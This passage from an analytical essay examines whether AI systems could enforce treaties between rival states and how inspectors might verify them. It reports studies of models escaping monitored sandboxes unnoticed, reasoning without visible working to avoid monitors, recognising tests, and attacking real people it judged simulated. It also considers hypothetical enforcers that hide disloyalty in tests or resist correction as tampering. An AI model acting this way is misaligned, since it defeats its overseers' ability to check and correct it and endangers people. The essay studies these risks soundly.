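*Treaty-Following AI* also has no settled method for checking that a state's agents still follow the treaty after deployment, or that the next version will. States could lock a certified model against changes, but it would then fall behind the newer systems it might have to restrain. They could instead have the agents ensure that their successors follow the treaty, but the agents might then need more authority and network access than most governments would grant, and a misaligned agent could abuse both. The paper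 concedes that present agents are probably too unreliable for direct use in the scheme.

### What counting chips can and cannot show

To keep rival forces within its reach, an AI enforcer would need to know where powerful AI systems could be running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a detailed scheme for finding this out. People would run the scheme, since the treaty is meant to stop the development of more capable AI, but an AI enforcer would need much the same information.

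The scheme works because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100s, AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

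The draft also limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years, so a small hidden cluster would be slow to produce anything the treaty bans.

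Inspectors would first have to tell whether a group of chips was training a new model or running an existing one. This would require continuing physical access, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how a chip was being used. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that inspectors could also confirm that nobody had altered a model's weights, or compare a data centre's electricity use with the amount of reasoning its agents wrote down, which might expose hidden work. Some companies already let foreign governments examine their source code in secure facilities, and states could adapt that arrangement for AI.

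Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit ineffective. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a single chip could do the work of today's 16 within three years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

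None of this reveals what a model's goals are. Two training runs could use the same chips and the same number of operations, yet one could produce a system that upheld the treaty and the other a system that secretly served one of the governments. Changing a finished model's behaviour can also take very little computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made models less deceptive with training runs of about 30 minutes on one chip, several thousand times below the draft treaty's lower limit. An enforcer would probably be much larger than those models, but a similar amount of training might make a model more deceptive just as easily, and a chip inspector could not tell the two kinds of training apart.

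Chip monitoring also becomes less useful once dangerous models exist, because a state can then gain an advantage by running them. The draft proposes stopping before anyone trains such a model, and acknowledges that governments that waited longer would need more intrusive controls on how people used the chips.

### What inspectors could learn in 2026

MacAskill's version of a treaty between two countries depends on advances in interpretability, which might let each side read an enforcer's goals from its weights. Two leading research teams have since moved away from the most ambitious form of that work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours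 research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as reading a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

These tools could help inspectors notice an enforcer misbehaving. But two rivals about to hand over their weapons would want to know beforehand how it would behave for decades. Predicting that is closer to the goal both teams have put aside for now.

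#### Reading a model's reasoning

Inspectors can also read what a model writes while it works on a problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a promising addition to other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to do this.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring whether AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

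*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Such a model could work out how to evade a treaty without leaving any written reasoning for an inspector to read.

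AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while another AI system monitored their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the model was following instructions, so the test measures its ability to escape rather than any wish to do so. But treaty inspectors might often have to work without seeing an AI's reasoning too, since few governments would give a rival that access to their military systems.

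#### Models that suspect a test

The obvious way to check an enforcer's goals is to stage breaches and see what it does. This tells us less if the enforcer can tell a staged breach from a real one. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

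A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for a link by examining the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the model's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so outsiders cannot correct for it.

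Testing could still work if the enforcer sometimes failed to recognise a test. Suppose a disloyal enforcer recognised 99 per cent of staged breaches, behaved well in those and revealed its disloyalty in the rest. Two hundred independent tests would have about an 87 per cent chance of exposing it. If it recognised every test, no number of them would help. Staged wars between great powers might be especially easy to recognise, because it is hard to fake so much of the world convincingly.

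An enforcer could also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An enforcer's answers about how it understood the treaty would therefore be a poor guide to its conduct, and an enforcer that mistook a real crisis for an exercise could start a war.

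#### Training for cases that have never happened

An AI enforcer's main advantage over an automatic device would be its judgement in unforeseen cases, but designers cannot train it on those cases and would have to hope that good behaviour in training carried over. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An enforcer might handle thousands of practice disputes correctly and still act unpredictably the first time a great power defied it.

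Rivals would also have to agree on how much inspectors could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of Anthropic's analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But no government would rely on a rival's enforcer on those terms. Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access, but a foreign power would probably need to examine the AI's weights, which might amount to handing it the technology.

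### How much doubt a deal can survive

Verification may not need to be perfect. On a more optimistic view, it only has to be good enough to make a deal better than no deal, and the outcome without a deal may be terrible.

In the earlier war example, the declining state could expect 4 from fighting and 5 from an equal split. If it feared that the enforcer secretly served its rival and would leave it with nothing, it would still do better by signing as long as it put the chance of this below 20 per cent. In Moorhouse's great-power example, a state with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning could accept a chance of up to 46 per cent. A state that dreads ruin can tolerate so much doubt because it already faces a 50 per cent chance of ruin without a deal.

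However, an AI-enforced deal also has to be better than other deals. If the declining state could get a treaty with human inspectors that was worth 4.5 to it, it would reject the AI enforcer unless the chance of betrayal was below 10 per cent. A treaty that people can enforce for a few years may also give researchers time to make the AI version safer.

More capable AI systems might reduce the doubt themselves. Systems that each government already trusted could inspect each other's weights, or jointly train a successor to act as the enforcer while each watched what the other contributed. By then, leaders might already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, so relying on it to uphold a treaty would be a smaller step than it seems today. (Dependence is not evidence of good goals, though, and a leader may keep using a system because stopping would be worse.)

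There is some evidence that AI can improve alignment. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers with Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten faults, including deception and flattery. The automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already built tests for all ten faults, so the automated researchers could check whether their methods worked. There is no such test for a hidden loyalty that would appear only in a real crisis. A joint successor would also be only as trustworthy as the systems that trained it.

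The evidence from 2026 does not show that current models are disposed to betray anyone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about future ones. But an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would be one of those future systems. If oversight keeps weakening as models improve, the most capable enforcers will also be the hardest to check.

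### A permanent enforcer with slightly wrong goals

An enforcer could also have a flaw that neither side planted. Suppose two states want it to prevent either from dominating the other, but in training it acquires the slightly different goal of keeping their measured military strength equal. Both goals lead to the same action in every test. Decades later, one state develops a cheap source of energy that would make both much richer but would strengthen its own army more than the other's, and the enforcer blocks it. It might go on to block most new technology, since almost any invention helps one side more than the other.

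Ordinary testing could easily miss a flaw like this. If an enforcer passed 30,000 independent tests without a mistake, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that it went wrong in fewer than one decision in 10,000. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that each agent will make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At 100,000 decisions a year, the enforcer could still make up to ten serious mistakes annually, assuming the tests resembled the cases it would face.

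Comparing the enforcer with a stored original would not reveal the flaw either, because the original would have it too. If the two governments found the flaw another way and tried to correct it, the enforcer might treat the correction as tampering.

The harm from the flaw would depend heavily on whether anyone could fix it. Suppose the flaw destroyed a fifth of the territory's yield each period, and the states used a discount factor of 0.99. They would lose about 2 per cent of the territory's total value if they corrected the flaw after ten periods, and 20 per cent if they never could. People outside the agreement might lose much more, and the two governments would have little reason to count those losses when deciding how much risk to accept.

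The states could begin by letting the enforcer only report breaches, and give it weapons later if its record was good. They could also keep a joint power to switch it off, but a government that gained from a flaw in the enforcer could refuse to use that power.
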